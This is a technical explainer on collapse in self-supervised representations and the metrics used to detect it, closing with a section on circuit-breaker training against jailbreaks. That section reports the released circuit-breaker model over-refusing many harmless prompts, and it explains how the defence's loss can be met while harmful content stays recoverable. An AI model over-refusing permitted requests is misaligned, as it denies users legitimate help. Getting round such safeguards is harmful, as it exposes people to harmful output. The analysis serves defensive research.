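In principle, this covers everything the variance and covariance terms do, and more. When we project the four points onto the direction (1, −1)/√2, every value is 0, and φ is 1 for all t. Even along the coordinate axes, where the points pass VICReg's variance test, the values are all 1 or −1, so they don't follow a bell curve. SIGReg is also above zero for the circle, because its projections don't follow a bell curve either.

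The argument for a Gaussian assumes that we don't know how people will use the representations. A linear probe needs a large weight to read a feature that varies little, but if the probe is trained with a penalty on large weights, the penalty shrinks that weight. Balestriero and LeCun prove that for any embeddings with uneven variances, there is some task on which a probe trained this way has more bias than it would if the same total variance were spread equally. For nonlinear probes, they find that the Gaussian is the unique best distribution. They report 79% accuracy on ImageNet, but with a vision transformer far larger than the ResNet-50 used for the figures above.

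Das and Chaudhari (2026) object in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that this argument concerns the worst case over all possible tasks, whereas natural tasks have structure. They also show that the Gaussian target conflicts with the invariance term. If all views of image i have embeddings of length ρᵢ, the invariance term is proportional to Σᵢ ρᵢ²Dᵢ, where Dᵢ measures how much those embeddings differ in direction. Giving ambiguous images shorter vectors lowers this sum, but length and direction are independent in an isotropic Gaussian.

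On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SIGReg reached 78.92% accuracy. A replacement that separately enforces the right distribution of lengths, an even spread of directions and the independence of the two reached 79.98%. Dropping the independence requirement raised accuracy to 81.00%. This is decent evidence that the target is too strict, although the differences are small.

### What SIGReg fails to detect

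A more basic problem with SIGReg is that a finite batch can satisfy it without filling the space. Das and Chaudhari confined batches of 256 embeddings in 64 dimensions to a random 48-dimensional subspace and adjusted them by gradient descent to minimise SIGReg. They then used the penalty as a statistical test, at the 5% level, to distinguish these batches from real Gaussian samples. The test accepted all of the batches, and their SIGReg values were lower than those of any of the real samples. When they confined the batches to 32 dimensions, the test still accepted 90%.

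Their explanation compares two quantities. If Gaussian data fill only r of d dimensions but keep the same total variance, the variance along a random line differs from line to line, and the spread of these values is

2(d − r) / (r(d + 2)).

Even for perfect Gaussian data, a variance estimated from n examples fluctuates by about 2/n. With d = 64 and r = 48, the first quantity is 0.010. The second, 2/n, is 0.008 for a batch of 256, so the missing dimensions are hard to distinguish from sampling noise. It falls to 0.002 for a batch of 1,024, and in the experiments the test did reject the 48-dimensional batches at that size. Projecting onto more lines did not help, since neither quantity depends on the number of lines, K.

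When half the dimensions are unused, the two quantities are about equal at n = d. For a language model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, SIGReg would therefore need well over 4,000 independent examples per batch to detect this reliably.

The batches in this test are artificial. But LeJEPA's actual embeddings also had an effective dimensionality much smaller than d throughout training.

### When the main loss is stronger

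A penalty's effect also depends on the other terms in the loss. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) reports training a small vision transformer on STL-10, with five random seeds per setting. The loss combined an invariance term between views, a term for predicting the representations of hidden image patches, and SIGReg with a weight of 0.05. With mean squared error (MSE) as the invariance term, the 256-dimensional embeddings settled at an effective rank of 9.4, meaning they used about nine directions. With SimCLR's contrastive loss instead, the effective rank was 87.5. Accuracy on STL-10 was 49.2% with MSE and 55.0% with the contrastive loss.

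The same paper proves that a constant encoder cannot minimise the total loss if SIGReg or VICReg's penalties have any positive weight. This is consistent with an output that varies in only nine directions, because such an output is not constant. The paper also describes the penalties' gradients as positive at collapse, but the proof shows only that the penalties themselves are positive. The gradient of VICReg's variance term is zero when all embeddings coincide, since no value differs from the mean. Training escapes collapse only because the term amplifies any small differences between embeddings.

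Giakoumoglou and colleagues attribute the low rank to MSE pulling the embeddings together harder than SIGReg pushes them apart. Increasing SIGReg's weight raised the rank but somewhat reduced accuracy. This imbalance probably explains part of the low rank, but it cannot explain all of it, because SIGReg alone reached an effective rank of only 7.3. The comparison with the contrastive loss is also confounded, because MSE had a weight of 1.0 and the contrastive loss 0.1.

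The paper describes the embeddings trained with MSE and patch prediction but no penalty as collapsed, yet reports an effective rank of 164.5 for them. Effective rank ignores overall scale, so this number may reflect tiny differences between nearly identical embeddings. High rank also did not guarantee useful embeddings. With the contrastive loss, VICReg's penalties gave the highest rank of all, 248.4, but an accuracy of 51.1%, about four points below SIGReg.

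### When the penalty is on the wrong layer

The penalties usually act on the head's output, but the encoder is the part researchers keep. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *SADL* that the encoder can be badly degraded even when the output is well spread. Their experiments used four simulated control tasks and world models, which predict how an action will change the representation of a scene.

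The cause is batch normalisation in the head, which subtracts the batch average from each coordinate. Adding the same vector to every representation in the batch shifts the output of the head's first linear layer by the same amount for every example, and the normalisation removes that shift. Any loss computed after the normalisation therefore has no gradient along the shared vector.

This matters because the shared vector is large from the start. In a newly initialised encoder, differences between inputs made up about 0.01% of the representations' energy (their total squared length). After an epoch of training with a penalty on the head's output, they still made up only 3–5% of the energy in the encoder, but 30–42% in the head's output, because the head had amplified them.

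Sun and colleagues count a run as collapsed when less than 5% of the encoder's energy is in differences between inputs. In ten runs of the model LeWorldModel with SIGReg and Flash, a fast implementation of attention, five collapsed and the other five were degraded. With a different implementation of attention, none of ten runs collapsed, but all were degraded.

Their remedy, SADL (supply and demand loss), adds a penalty on the encoder itself. It first computes a score q between 0 and 1 for how varied the head's output is and how well it satisfies the existing penalty. It then computes a score k for the encoder, which is the smaller of two numbers. One measures how much the representations vary and in how many directions, relative to their total energy including the shared vector. The other measures how much of that variation reaches the head's output. The added loss is

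[log((q + ε)/(k + ε))]², applied only when k is below q.

A stop-gradient on the head's output makes training raise k instead of lowering q. With SADL, all ten LeWorldModel runs ended in a normal state. After one epoch, differences between inputs made up 98.6% of the encoder's energy. The effective rank had risen from 14.5 to 52.7, and success on the control tasks from 31.9% to 65.0%.

Most of this gain seems to come from the choice of layer. When Sun and colleagues applied VICReg's variance and covariance terms directly to the encoder of their other model, INTACT, all 15 runs ended normally and the best setting reached 94.75% success, against 95.42% for SADL. SADL's lead was larger in the worst run, at 91.17% against 87.42%, so it depends less on a well-chosen weight. The explanation applies only to heads with batch normalisation, and the encoders were small.

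A penalty on the right layer can still have the same blind spot if its statistics subtract the mean. For example, adding 100 to every coordinate of the four well-spread points (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) leaves VICReg's variance and covariance terms at zero, but all four vectors then point in the same direction to within about one degree. Because RMSNorm discards length, a transformer layer that begins with it would receive nearly identical inputs. SIGReg would detect the shift because its target has mean zero.

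### When the batch is too small

All of these penalties estimate the spread from one batch. With a single example there is no spread to measure. With n examples, the covariance matrix has at most n − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, so in a small batch the coordinates have to be correlated. If every coordinate has variance 1, VICReg's covariance term cannot fall below

d/(n − 1) − 1,

however well the encoder spreads its inputs in general. For 384-dimensional vectors this minimum is about 5 with a batch of 64 and 127 with a batch of 4. The only way to get below it is to reduce the variance. Even at VICReg's own settings, 8,192 dimensions and a batch of 2,048, the minimum is about 3, whereas the variance term never exceeds 1. That may be one reason why equal weights led to collapse. It can't be the only one, since raising the variance weight alone to 10 did not prevent it.

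Small batches are sometimes unavoidable, for example when each input is a three-dimensional medical scan. *IConE* (Almpanakis and Kreshuk, 2026) therefore applies the penalty to a table of trainable vectors, called anchors, instead of to the batch. The table has one anchor for every example in the training set. The loss has three terms. The first pulls the views of an example together, and the second pulls each view towards its example's anchor. The third pushes the anchors apart by penalizing the squared cosine between any two whose cosine is positive. Only the first two terms train the encoder. The third acts on the whole table at every step, even with a batch of one. An anchor works much like a frozen reference, except that it changes during training.

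On six three-dimensional medical datasets, Almpanakis and Kreshuk classified each test example by its nearest neighbour among the frozen representations:

| Method | Accuracy, batch of 4 (%) | Accuracy, batch of 64 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IConE | 63.6 | 62.5 |
| VICReg | 50.8 | 59.1 |
| SimCLR | 49.9 | 53.1 |
| BYOL | 54.6 | 58.1 |

On two-dimensional images, VICReg performed best of the methods at larger batch sizes, but its performance dropped sharply at smaller ones. In a toy problem with five overlapping classes, removing the repulsion between anchors squeezed the representations into a small arc and cut nearest-neighbour accuracy from 88% to 57%.

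Comparing every pair of anchors takes more memory as the dataset grows. With 100,000 examples and a batch of 4, IConE would need 637 GB. Replacing the pairwise push with VICReg's variance and covariance terms, computed over the whole table, reduces this to 1.7 GB and changes accuracy by only one or two points. These statistics therefore work well over the full dataset, even though they fail on a batch of four. They still cover only the training examples, because an input outside the training set has no anchor.

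## How collapse is measured

Since the loss curve does not reveal collapse, researchers compute separate statistics on the representations. Most of these need no labels, and several closely resemble VICReg's penalties. Each detects only some forms of collapse.

Measuring collapse starts with a matrix Z that has one row for each of N inputs (or tokens) and one column for each of d coordinates.

### Standard deviation and cosine similarity

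The per-dimension standard deviation is the standard deviation of each column of Z, usually averaged over the columns. Chen and He scaled every row to length one before using it to check SimSiam for collapse. Without that scaling, it rises when the vectors' norms grow, which is useful, but it also falls when the vectors shrink without losing any information.

The mean pairwise cosine similarity is

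s = Σ cos(zᵢ, zⱼ) / (N(N − 1)), summed over all i ≠ j.

It equals 1 when all vectors point the same way and is close to 0 when they scatter evenly.

These two measures contain almost the same information. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) gives an identity that, for vectors of length one, reduces to s = 1 − the sum of the column variances. In SimSiam's 2,048 dimensions, s is therefore about 0 when every column has a standard deviation of 0.022, and about 0.75 when every column has a standard deviation of 0.011.

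Both measures detect complete collapse but miss dimensional collapse. Wang and Isola (2020) point out in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* that any distribution with mean zero achieves the lowest possible average dot product. For example, if half the vectors point one way and half point the opposite way, they all lie on a single line, but s is still about 0.

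### The covariance spectrum and effective rank

The covariance matrix of Z has d eigenvalues, which together form the covariance spectrum. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one of d perpendicular directions. Dimensional collapse appears as eigenvalues near zero, which is how Jing and colleagues found it in SimCLR.

To reduce the spectrum to one number, we could count the eigenvalues above some threshold, but the answer would depend on the threshold. Effective rank avoids this. Divide each eigenvalue by their sum to get shares pᵢ, and compute

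effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

If k directions have equal shares and the rest have none, the result is exactly k. For the shares (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), the entropy is

0.5 · log 2 + 2 · 0.25 · log 4 = 1.04,

and exp(1.04) is about 2.83. The vectors vary in three directions, but unevenly, so the count comes out a little under three.

The best-known version is RankMe (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022), which uses a formula from a 2007 paper by Roy and Vetterli. Unlike the version above, it computes the shares from the singular values of Z instead of the covariance eigenvalues, and it does not subtract the mean from Z.

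### Singular values or eigenvalues

When the data have zero mean, the singular values of the data matrix are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues. Taking square roots makes the shares more even. For example, if the eigenvalue shares are (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), the effective rank computed from the singular values is 2.96.

That gap is small, but it becomes very large when one direction dominates. Wang computed both versions on the same activations from a middle layer of the language model Qwen3-0.6B, where one direction held 99.5% of the variance. The covariance version gave 1.06 out of a possible 1,024, and RankMe gave 120.13. The difference between the formulas can produce a gap of this kind by itself. If the other 0.5% were spread evenly over the remaining 1,023 directions, the covariance version would give 1.07 and RankMe would give 227. Papers call both measures "effective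 rank", so their figures are comparable only if they used the same formula.

Subtracting the mean before computing RankMe can also change the result. When Wang fine-tuned the same model with too high a learning rate, RankMe fell in all three runs, but the mean-subtracted version rose in two of them.

Effective rank is a poor test for complete collapse. If all rows are exactly equal, the covariance is zero and its effective rank is undefined. In practice, tiny differences remain and can make the effective rank high, as may have happened in Giakoumoglou and colleagues' experiments. RankMe is less affected because it counts the shared mean as one large direction, but it can still be high when the vectors are almost identical. For example, adding independent noise with standard deviation 1/1,024 to each coordinate of many copies of a vector of length 1 in 1,024 dimensions gives a mean pairwise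 cosine of 0.999 and a RankMe of about 64.

### Stable rank

Stable rank compares the total squared size of Z with the part along its strongest direction:

stable rank = Σ σᵢ² / σ₁²,

where σ₁ is the largest singular value. For the eigenvalue shares (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) it is 1/0.5, or 2.

Stable rank detects a single dominant direction but does not measure how the remainder is distributed. If one direction holds 90% of the squared size, stable rank is 1.11 whether the other 10% lies in one direction or is spread evenly over a hundred. Effective rank computed from singular values is 1.75 in the first case and 59 in the second.

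In *Representations Have Trajectories*, Gowda and Mittal (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10. One convolutional network reached 90.35% test accuracy with a stable rank close to 1 but an effective rank above 10. They conclude that stable rank alone cannot identify complete collapse, and they diagnose it only when stable rank stays at or below 1.05 and effective rank ends at or below 1.5. All 41 plain convolutional networks that met both criteria performed at chance. These networks learned from labels, but the weakness is in the formula for stable rank, so it applies to any training method.

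(What they call collapse is in fact closer to a single shared direction than to a single shared vector. Inputs that differ only in length along one line also have a stable rank of 1.)

### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola proposed a pair of measures for vectors of length one. Alignment is the average distance between two views of the same input, usually squared:

alignment = average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖².

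Lower is better, and this is just the invariance penalty again, so complete collapse gets a perfect score of 0. Uniformity is there to catch that case:

uniformity = log of the average of exp(−t‖f(x) − f(y)‖²),

where x and y are unrelated inputs and t is often 2. Lower is again better. Complete collapse gives 0, and vectors spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere give about −4. Wang and Isola proved that the contrastive loss optimises both properties as the number of negative examples grows, and reported that the two measures agree strongly with accuracy on later tasks.

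Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking The Uniformity Metric in Self-Supervised Learning*, criticised Wang and Isola's uniformity measure. They list four properties that a measure of uniformity should have. It should not change when the inputs are reordered, or when the whole dataset is duplicated. It should get worse when every vector repeats its own coordinates, or gains extra coordinates that are always zero. Wang and Isola's measure has only the first property. In a simulation, it barely changed when 80% of the coordinates were set to zero.

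Uniformity can detect a collapse to two or three directions, but it barely changes when representations lose about 200 of 256 dimensions. Two random unit vectors in m dimensions have a dot product with mean 0 and variance 1/m, so uniformity at t = 2 is roughly −4 + 8/m. Going from 256 dimensions to 51 changes it only from −3.97 to −3.84.

The last two of the four properties are debatable. Repeating coordinates or adding zeros destroys no information, so these properties make sense only if unused capacity is itself a fault. Fang and colleagues offer some evidence that it is. They built a replacement metric from the distance between the representations and an isotropic Gaussian, and used it as an extra penalty in training. On CIFAR-100, this raised the accuracy of MoCo v2, a contrastive method, from 60.3% to 63.7%. Barlow Twins, which already spreads its outputs well, gained only 0.3 points.

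### The measures on four small batches

The small batches from the discussion of VICReg illustrate the differences. The first column uses the four well-spread points (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the second uses the points on a line. The third adds 100 to every coordinate of the well-spread points, and the fourth multiplies every coordinate by 100.

| Measure | Well spread | On a line | Shifted | Lengthened |
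|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, unscaled | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 115 |
| Standard deviation, rows of length one | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.006 | 0.82 |
| Mean pairwise cosine | −0.33 | −0.33 | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| Effective rank, covariance | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| RankMe | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 2.00 |
| Stable rank, mean kept | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Uniformity (t = 2) | −4.40 | −1.10 | 0.00 | −4.40 |

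Only the unscaled standard deviation responds to norm growth. The average length of the vectors would detect it more directly, and takes less compute than anything in the table.

### LiDAR

All the measures in the table treat every kind of variation alike. Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, count only the directions that help tell one input from another. They treat each image as its own class and its distorted views as the members of that class. Let B be the covariance of the class averages, and let W be the covariance of the views around their own class average, plus a small constant on the diagonal. LiDAR is the effective rank, computed from eigenvalues, of

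W^(−1/2) B W^(−1/2).

Suppose the embeddings have two directions, each with total variance 5. In the first, differences between images contribute 4 and differences between views contribute 1. In the second, differences between views contribute all 5. The ordinary covariance has an effective rank of 2. Ignoring the small constant, LiDAR's matrix has eigenvalues 4 and 0, so LiDAR is 1.

LiDAR detects dimensional collapse, including cases that RankMe misses because of noise. Like other effective ranks, it is largely insensitive to overall scale, so it does not detect norm growth. It also does not detect a large shared offset, because it subtracts the overall mean. It takes more computation as well. Thilak and colleagues used 1,000 images with 50 views each for some methods and 10,000 images with 10 views each for VICReg.

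### Linear probes

A linear probe, the frozen-encoder test used to get the ImageNet accuracies above, directly checks whether the representations still encode a particular distinction. If collapse is complete, the probe performs no better than chance.

A good probe score shows only that the representation preserves the distinctions in the labels. Neural collapse reduces a ten-class classifier's features to about nine directions, but a probe for those ten classes would still do very well. Probes also don't detect norm growth, because they can compensate with smaller weights. They can fail to detect a nearly complete collapse for the same reason. In the one-weight encoder, a probe could undo a weight of 0.01 by multiplying by 100.

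The method used to fit the probe can also affect the result. In *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) found that the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value correlated with probe accuracy. The correlation disappeared when they replaced the linear probe with a nearest-neighbour classifier. They attributed the correlation to the least-squares solver, which performs poorly when the singular values are very uneven, even if the representation contains the relevant information.

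### Evidence that rank predicts accuracy

In theory, probe accuracy should be linked to rank, because a linear classifier cannot create new directions. If the representations span fewer directions than a task needs, the classifier cannot fit it. Garrido and colleagues show that the best possible training accuracy rises with rank and levels off once the rank exceeds the number of classes.

The RankMe paper tested the metric on 110 image encoders from five self-supervised methods to see whether it could replace labels when choosing settings such as the learning rate. Choosing the setting with the highest RankMe lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than half a point on average, compared with choosing by labelled validation accuracy. An older alternative, α-ReQ, which measures how steeply the eigenvalues fall, did much worse in some cases. For VICReg, it chose a learning rate that gave 36.2% accuracy,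 while RankMe chose one that gave 59.7%, both measured with probes on the projection head's output.

Garrido and colleagues caution that RankMe should only be used to compare runs of the same method, and that a high rank is necessary but not sufficient for good accuracy. On a dataset of car models, for instance, the VICReg encoder with the highest rank was not the most accurate.

Thilak and colleagues then compared RankMe with LiDAR by scoring each with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if a measure puts the trained models in the same order as their probe accuracy and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. I-JEPA and data2vec in the table below both predict the representations of hidden parts of an input.

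| Models compared | RankMe | RankMe on distorted images | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, settings varied in a grid | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| I-JEPA, settings drawn at random | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VICReg | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

LiDAR does best in four of the five rows, partly because it uses distorted images. In the random search, RankMe on distorted images ordered the 20 models most accurately overall, but the model it ranked first had an accuracy of only 53.4%. The model LiDAR ranked first reached 61.2%, or 66.9% when LiDAR was computed on the slowly averaged target encoder. The best available model reached 69.0%.

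LiDAR also fails in some cases. For VICReg, it worked well on the encoder's representations but badly on the projection head's output, and with high-dimensional embeddings its correlation with accuracy was sometimes negative. Finding out which layer works requires labels, which makes a label-free measure less appealing.

### Evidence against

In the broadest comparison, Arputharaj and colleagues evaluated label-free measures on 260 vision models and six datasets. The most reliable measure was intrinsic dimensionality, which uses distances between nearest neighbours to estimate how many coordinates are needed to describe the data locally. But the reliability of every measure depended on the architecture and the training objective.

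Several narrower results from 2026 point the same way:

- *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026) found that the order of its encoders by effective rank did not match their order by accuracy at detecting disease.
- *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) describes runs in which RankMe rose while information became harder to read out of the features. Part of the rise came from a shrinking mean, but in most runs RankMe also rose with the mean subtracted.
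- *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) calls effective rank "predictive but not deterministic" of performance across 108 small language models. It measured the weight matrix that produces the output words, though, so the result may not carry over to activations.

The clearest reversal is in a language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which Wang fine-tuned on eight examples shown repeatedly. Loss on held-out text was 75% higher than after healthy fine-tuning (4.43 against 2.53), but covariance effective rank was nearly twice as high (329 against 175), and RankMe also rose. An excessive learning rate also worsened held-out loss, but RankMe with the mean subtracted fell. Anyone watching for a drop in rank would have rated the most damaged model as the healthiest. The rise occurred in all three runs, but they tested only one small model and one kind of damage, so we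 don't know how common it is.

### Which layer to measure

A measurement of collapse applies only to the layer it comes from. *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Manna, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) compares the spectra of the encoder's last two stages when SimCLR is trained with and without its projection head. Without the head, the last stage showed clear dimensional collapse, but the spectrum of the stage before it was almost the same as with the head.

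A linear layer with weights A maps inputs with covariance Σ to outputs with covariance AΣAᵀ. If Σ is the two-dimensional identity and A keeps the first coordinate but sets the second to zero, the output covariance has rank 1 although the input covariance has rank 2. A layer's output can therefore be low-rank even when the outputs of earlier layers are not. The proof in Manna and colleagues covers only linear layers, but their measurements come from ordinary nonlinear networks.

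One remedy penalises only the last layer, keeping the rows of its weight matrix perpendicular and of length one. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this raised accuracy without a projection head from 45.8% to 46.8%, while an earlier method that regularises every layer lowered it to 44.7%. The differences are small, but they are consistent with the damage being mostly in the last layer.

The opposite mistake is to assume the encoder is healthy because the projection head's outputs are well spread. Sun and colleagues' world models had well-spread outputs even though the encoder was badly degraded. It seems safest to measure the layer that later computation will use, along with the layers on either side.

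### What a high rank does not prove

Independent random numbers in every coordinate contain no information about the input, yet their effective rank is close to d, the maximum. Thilak and colleagues note that even a random mapping can have a high effective rank, and that a single linear layer can give the covariance almost any spectrum. In I-JEPA, they saw rank rise sharply early in training and then fall, and accuracy was best far from the peak in rank.

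Gowda and Mittal report that 18 of their 192 convolutional networks kept a high stable rank throughout training but failed to learn. The gradients in these networks had vanished, so the high rank was left over from the random starting weights.

LiDAR discounts noise that differs between views of an input, but not useless variation that is consistent across views. For example, an encoder could assign each image its own random vector and give every view of that image the same vector. Its RankMe and LiDAR scores would both be close to the maximum, but a linear probe tested on new images would perform at chance.

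## Representation rerouting, or circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues developed circuit breakers in 2024 as a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's trained refusals. Their main method, representation rerouting, trains the model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original model's, while its activations on harmless text stay roughly the same. An attacker may still get a harmful answer started, but the text that follows is usually nonsense.

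The method did very well in its first tests, but its loss measures only the angle between old and new activations, which can widen when a large new component outweighs the old one. The training also does not determine what happens on text that resembles neither the harmful nor the harmless examples. In later tests, the models refused many harmless requests, and several groups have since changed the loss.

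### The algorithm

Training uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen and supplies the reference activations. The other has LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices added to its fixed weights. Zou and colleagues put adapters in layers 0 to 20 of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Both models have 32 layers, so the later layers keep their original weights.

The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests with harmful answers. Llama 3 refuses most of these requests, so for that model Zou and colleagues removed requests and kept the harmful answers. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that sound harmful. For Llama 3, it also contains refusals.

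At step t of T, the training program draws a batch from each set and runs both models on it. Let h₀ be the frozen model's activation and h the trained model's. On harmful text, at layers 10 and 20, the rerouting loss is

L_s = max(0, cos(h, h₀)),

which reaches zero once the two vectors are perpendicular. On the retain set, the loss is the distance between them:

L_r = ‖h − h₀‖.

The optimiser changes the adapters to lower a weighted sum,

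L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_s + α(t/2T) · L_r.

The rerouting weight starts at α and the retain weight near zero, and both end at α/2. Training therefore disrupts the model first and repairs it later. Zou and colleagues trained for only 150 steps with 16 examples per batch, which took 20 minutes on one GPU.

New LoRA adapters normally output zero, so at the start of training the two models are identical and the retain loss is zero. The cosine between their representations is 1, its maximum. Its gradient has length sin θ/‖h‖, where θ is the angle between the vectors, so the gradient is also zero, and in exact arithmetic training would never begin. Presumably rounding errors separate the two models, and the gradient then grows with the angle.

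### What the retain loss excludes

The retain loss rules out any change that affects all text alike. If the model mapped every input to the same vector, or tripled the length of every activation, the distances on the retain set would be large. A retain loss based on cosine similarity instead of distance would not penalize the tripling.

It still allows collapse on harmful text, because mapping every harmful activation to a single vector c brings the rerouting loss to zero if c has no positive dot product with any of the original activations. This may be acceptable, since Zou and colleagues want harmful text to lead to incoherent or refusal-like activations, and a model that produces neither useful instructions nor harmful details has little need to tell harmful inputs apart. Two of the later methods train for this kind of collapse.

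The larger gap is that training never applies the losses to text unlike either set. Suppose the adapters compute a feature g, which is 1 on the harmful set and 0 on the retain set, and add g·v to the residual stream for some fixed vector v. Both losses can then be low. But a question about the health effects of an illegal drug might have g = 0.6, so the model would add 0.6v, and training gives no reason to expect either a normal answer or a disrupted one.

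Ablations by Zou and colleagues show that the results depend on the training data. Leaving refusals out of Llama 3's retain set lowered average attack success from 2.5% to 0.6%, but it also lowered the score on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, from 8.0 to 7.7. They also trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm. Each model resisted attacks in its own category well, but training on a narrow category, such as cybercrime, carried over to the others less than training on a broad one.

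### Growing in a new direction

A two-dimensional example shows how the rerouting loss can fall while the original content stays in place. Let the original activation be h₀ = (5, 0), and let the adapters add 45 in the second direction, so that h = (5, 45). The new length is √2050, or about 45.3, and the cosine is

25 / (5 × 45.3) = 0.11.

The loss has dropped from 1 to 0.11, but the first coordinate is still 5. Lengthening the vector along its old direction would not have lowered the loss, since (50, 0) still has a cosine of 1. The returns diminish as the vector grows, and getting the cosine down to 0.01 with the first coordinate still at 5 takes a vector of length 500.

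*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) identifies this problem with cosine similarity. Adding a large random direction lowers the similarity just as removing the original representation does.

The gradient of the cosine loss with respect to h is always perpendicular to h, so the loss does not itself make activations grow. If activations could move freely, small steps would rotate (5, 0) towards (0, 5) at constant length. But the optimiser changes weights, and layers add their outputs to the residual stream. The adapters only need to detect harmful text to add one fixed vector to every harmful token, whereas cancelling the original content means outputting its negative, which is different for every token. Adding a fixed vector is probably much easier to learn in 150 steps.

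A good reply to this worry is that later layers normalise the stream before reading it. With RMSNorm, (5, 0) becomes (1.41, 0), while (5, 45) becomes (0.16, 1.41), so the original component is about nine times weaker in the next layer's input. The layers above 20 have no adapters to amplify it again, and they can barely change the direction of such a long vector. Lengthening the vector in this way therefore changes what the model computes, whereas normalisation cancels growth along the existing direction.

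The reply seems right about what the model will write, but it does not show that the information is gone. A linear probe with weights nine times larger recovers the original component exactly, and a later layer that added (0, −45) would restore the original stream. Further fine-tuning could teach the model to do either. Growth in a new direction may be good enough to stop a deployed model from producing harmful text. However, Zou and colleagues describe a more ambitious aim, removing the model's ability to produce harmful outputs, and by that standard such growth is a trivial solution.

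Growth could also make mistakes on borderline text worse, because a weak false alarm has a large effect when v is very long. With g = 0.6 and v = (0, 45), the drug question's activation becomes (5, 27). Its cosine with the original is 0.18, so it is disrupted nearly as much as fully harmful text. Even g = 0.2 lowers the cosine to 0.49.

### Norms and failed targets in the original experiments

Zou and colleagues found that activation norms on harmful text often rose sharply once the circuit breaker took effect, although their training did not control the norms directly. For one prompt, in both model families, the norms rose clearly at layer 20 but not much at layer 10.

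These plots cover only a few prompts, and rising norms alone do not show that the original component survived. The share that remains is

h·h₀ / ‖h₀‖² = cos(h, h₀) × ‖h‖/‖h₀‖.

If a representation's norm grows ninefold and its cosine with the original falls to 0.11, nearly all of the original component remains, but if the cosine falls to 0.01, only 9% of it does. One of the Mistral examples fits neither case well, because the cosines fell only slightly while the norms in later layers rose sharply. Growth in a perpendicular direction would have lowered the cosines much more.

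Sondej and Yang compared cosine and dot-product losses more directly on Llama 3.1 8B. Minimising cosine similarity tended to increase activation norms, and it damaged the model more than a dot-product loss did for the same amount of unlearning.

Zou and colleagues also tried training harmful activations to match a target vector instead of using the cosine loss. On Llama 3, training failed to converge with a fixed random vector, as in the unlearning method RMU, or with a new random vector at every step whose coordinates were centred on zero. A new random vector at every step with positive coordinates worked, but average attack success was 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss.

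The difference between the two changing targets has a simple explanation. If ĥ and the target r both have length one, then

‖ĥ − r‖² = 2 − 2ĥ·r.

When r averages to zero, the expected loss is 2 for every ĥ, so no direction is better than any other and there is nothing to learn. But vectors with only positive coordinates do not average to zero. If each coordinate is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, r lies about 30 degrees from the direction (1, 1, …, 1) in high dimensions. The random target is therefore close to a fixed one, and the loss pulls the representations of all harmful text towards the same direction.

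By this reasoning, the fixed random vector should also have worked. It did on Mistral, where the average attack success rate was 2.8%, compared with 7.0% for the cosine loss, although the MT-Bench score was lower (7.1 compared with 7.5). The form of the target alone therefore can't explain the failure on Llama 3. That failure was also one of optimisation, so it provides little evidence about trivial solutions.

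### Results in 2024 and later tests

Zou and colleagues averaged attack success over nine attacks and one condition with plain harmful requests. Rerouting reduced this average from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3. MT-Bench scores barely changed, falling from 7.60 to 7.53 on Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 on Llama 3. On 500 harmless requests from real conversations, refusals rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3. Refusal keywords alone would have missed incoherent answers, so Zou and colleagues also counted answers with highly improbable text as refusals.

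Rerouting has been compared with a classifier that reads the model's activations and stops the model when it detects harm. With a small neural network as the classifier, attack success averaged 14.3% on Mistral and 6.8% on Llama 3 over five conditions, compared with 11.2% and 3.1% for rerouting. Much of rerouting's benefit may therefore come from recognising harmful text, regardless of how the activations are then changed. However, the test was easier for the classifier because the attacks did not target it.

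Over-refusal was worse on other data. In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the released Llama 3 circuit-breaker model on harmless prompts from two sources. They also used the same method to train their own version on data that included WildJailbreak.

| Llama 3 8B | Answers XSTest prompts (%) | Answers harmless WildJailbreak prompts (%) |
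|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1 | 92.0 |
| Released circuit breaker | 85.8 | 52.4 |
| Circuit breaker trained by Yousefpour and colleagues | 84.4 | 89.2 |

The released model had XSTest in its retain set and answers those prompts as often as before, but it answers far fewer of the WildJailbreak prompts, which were not in the set. The version trained partly on WildJailbreak does well on both. The harmful training data also differed, so the retain set may not explain the whole difference, but the results are roughly what we would expect if the retain loss protects only text similar to its examples.

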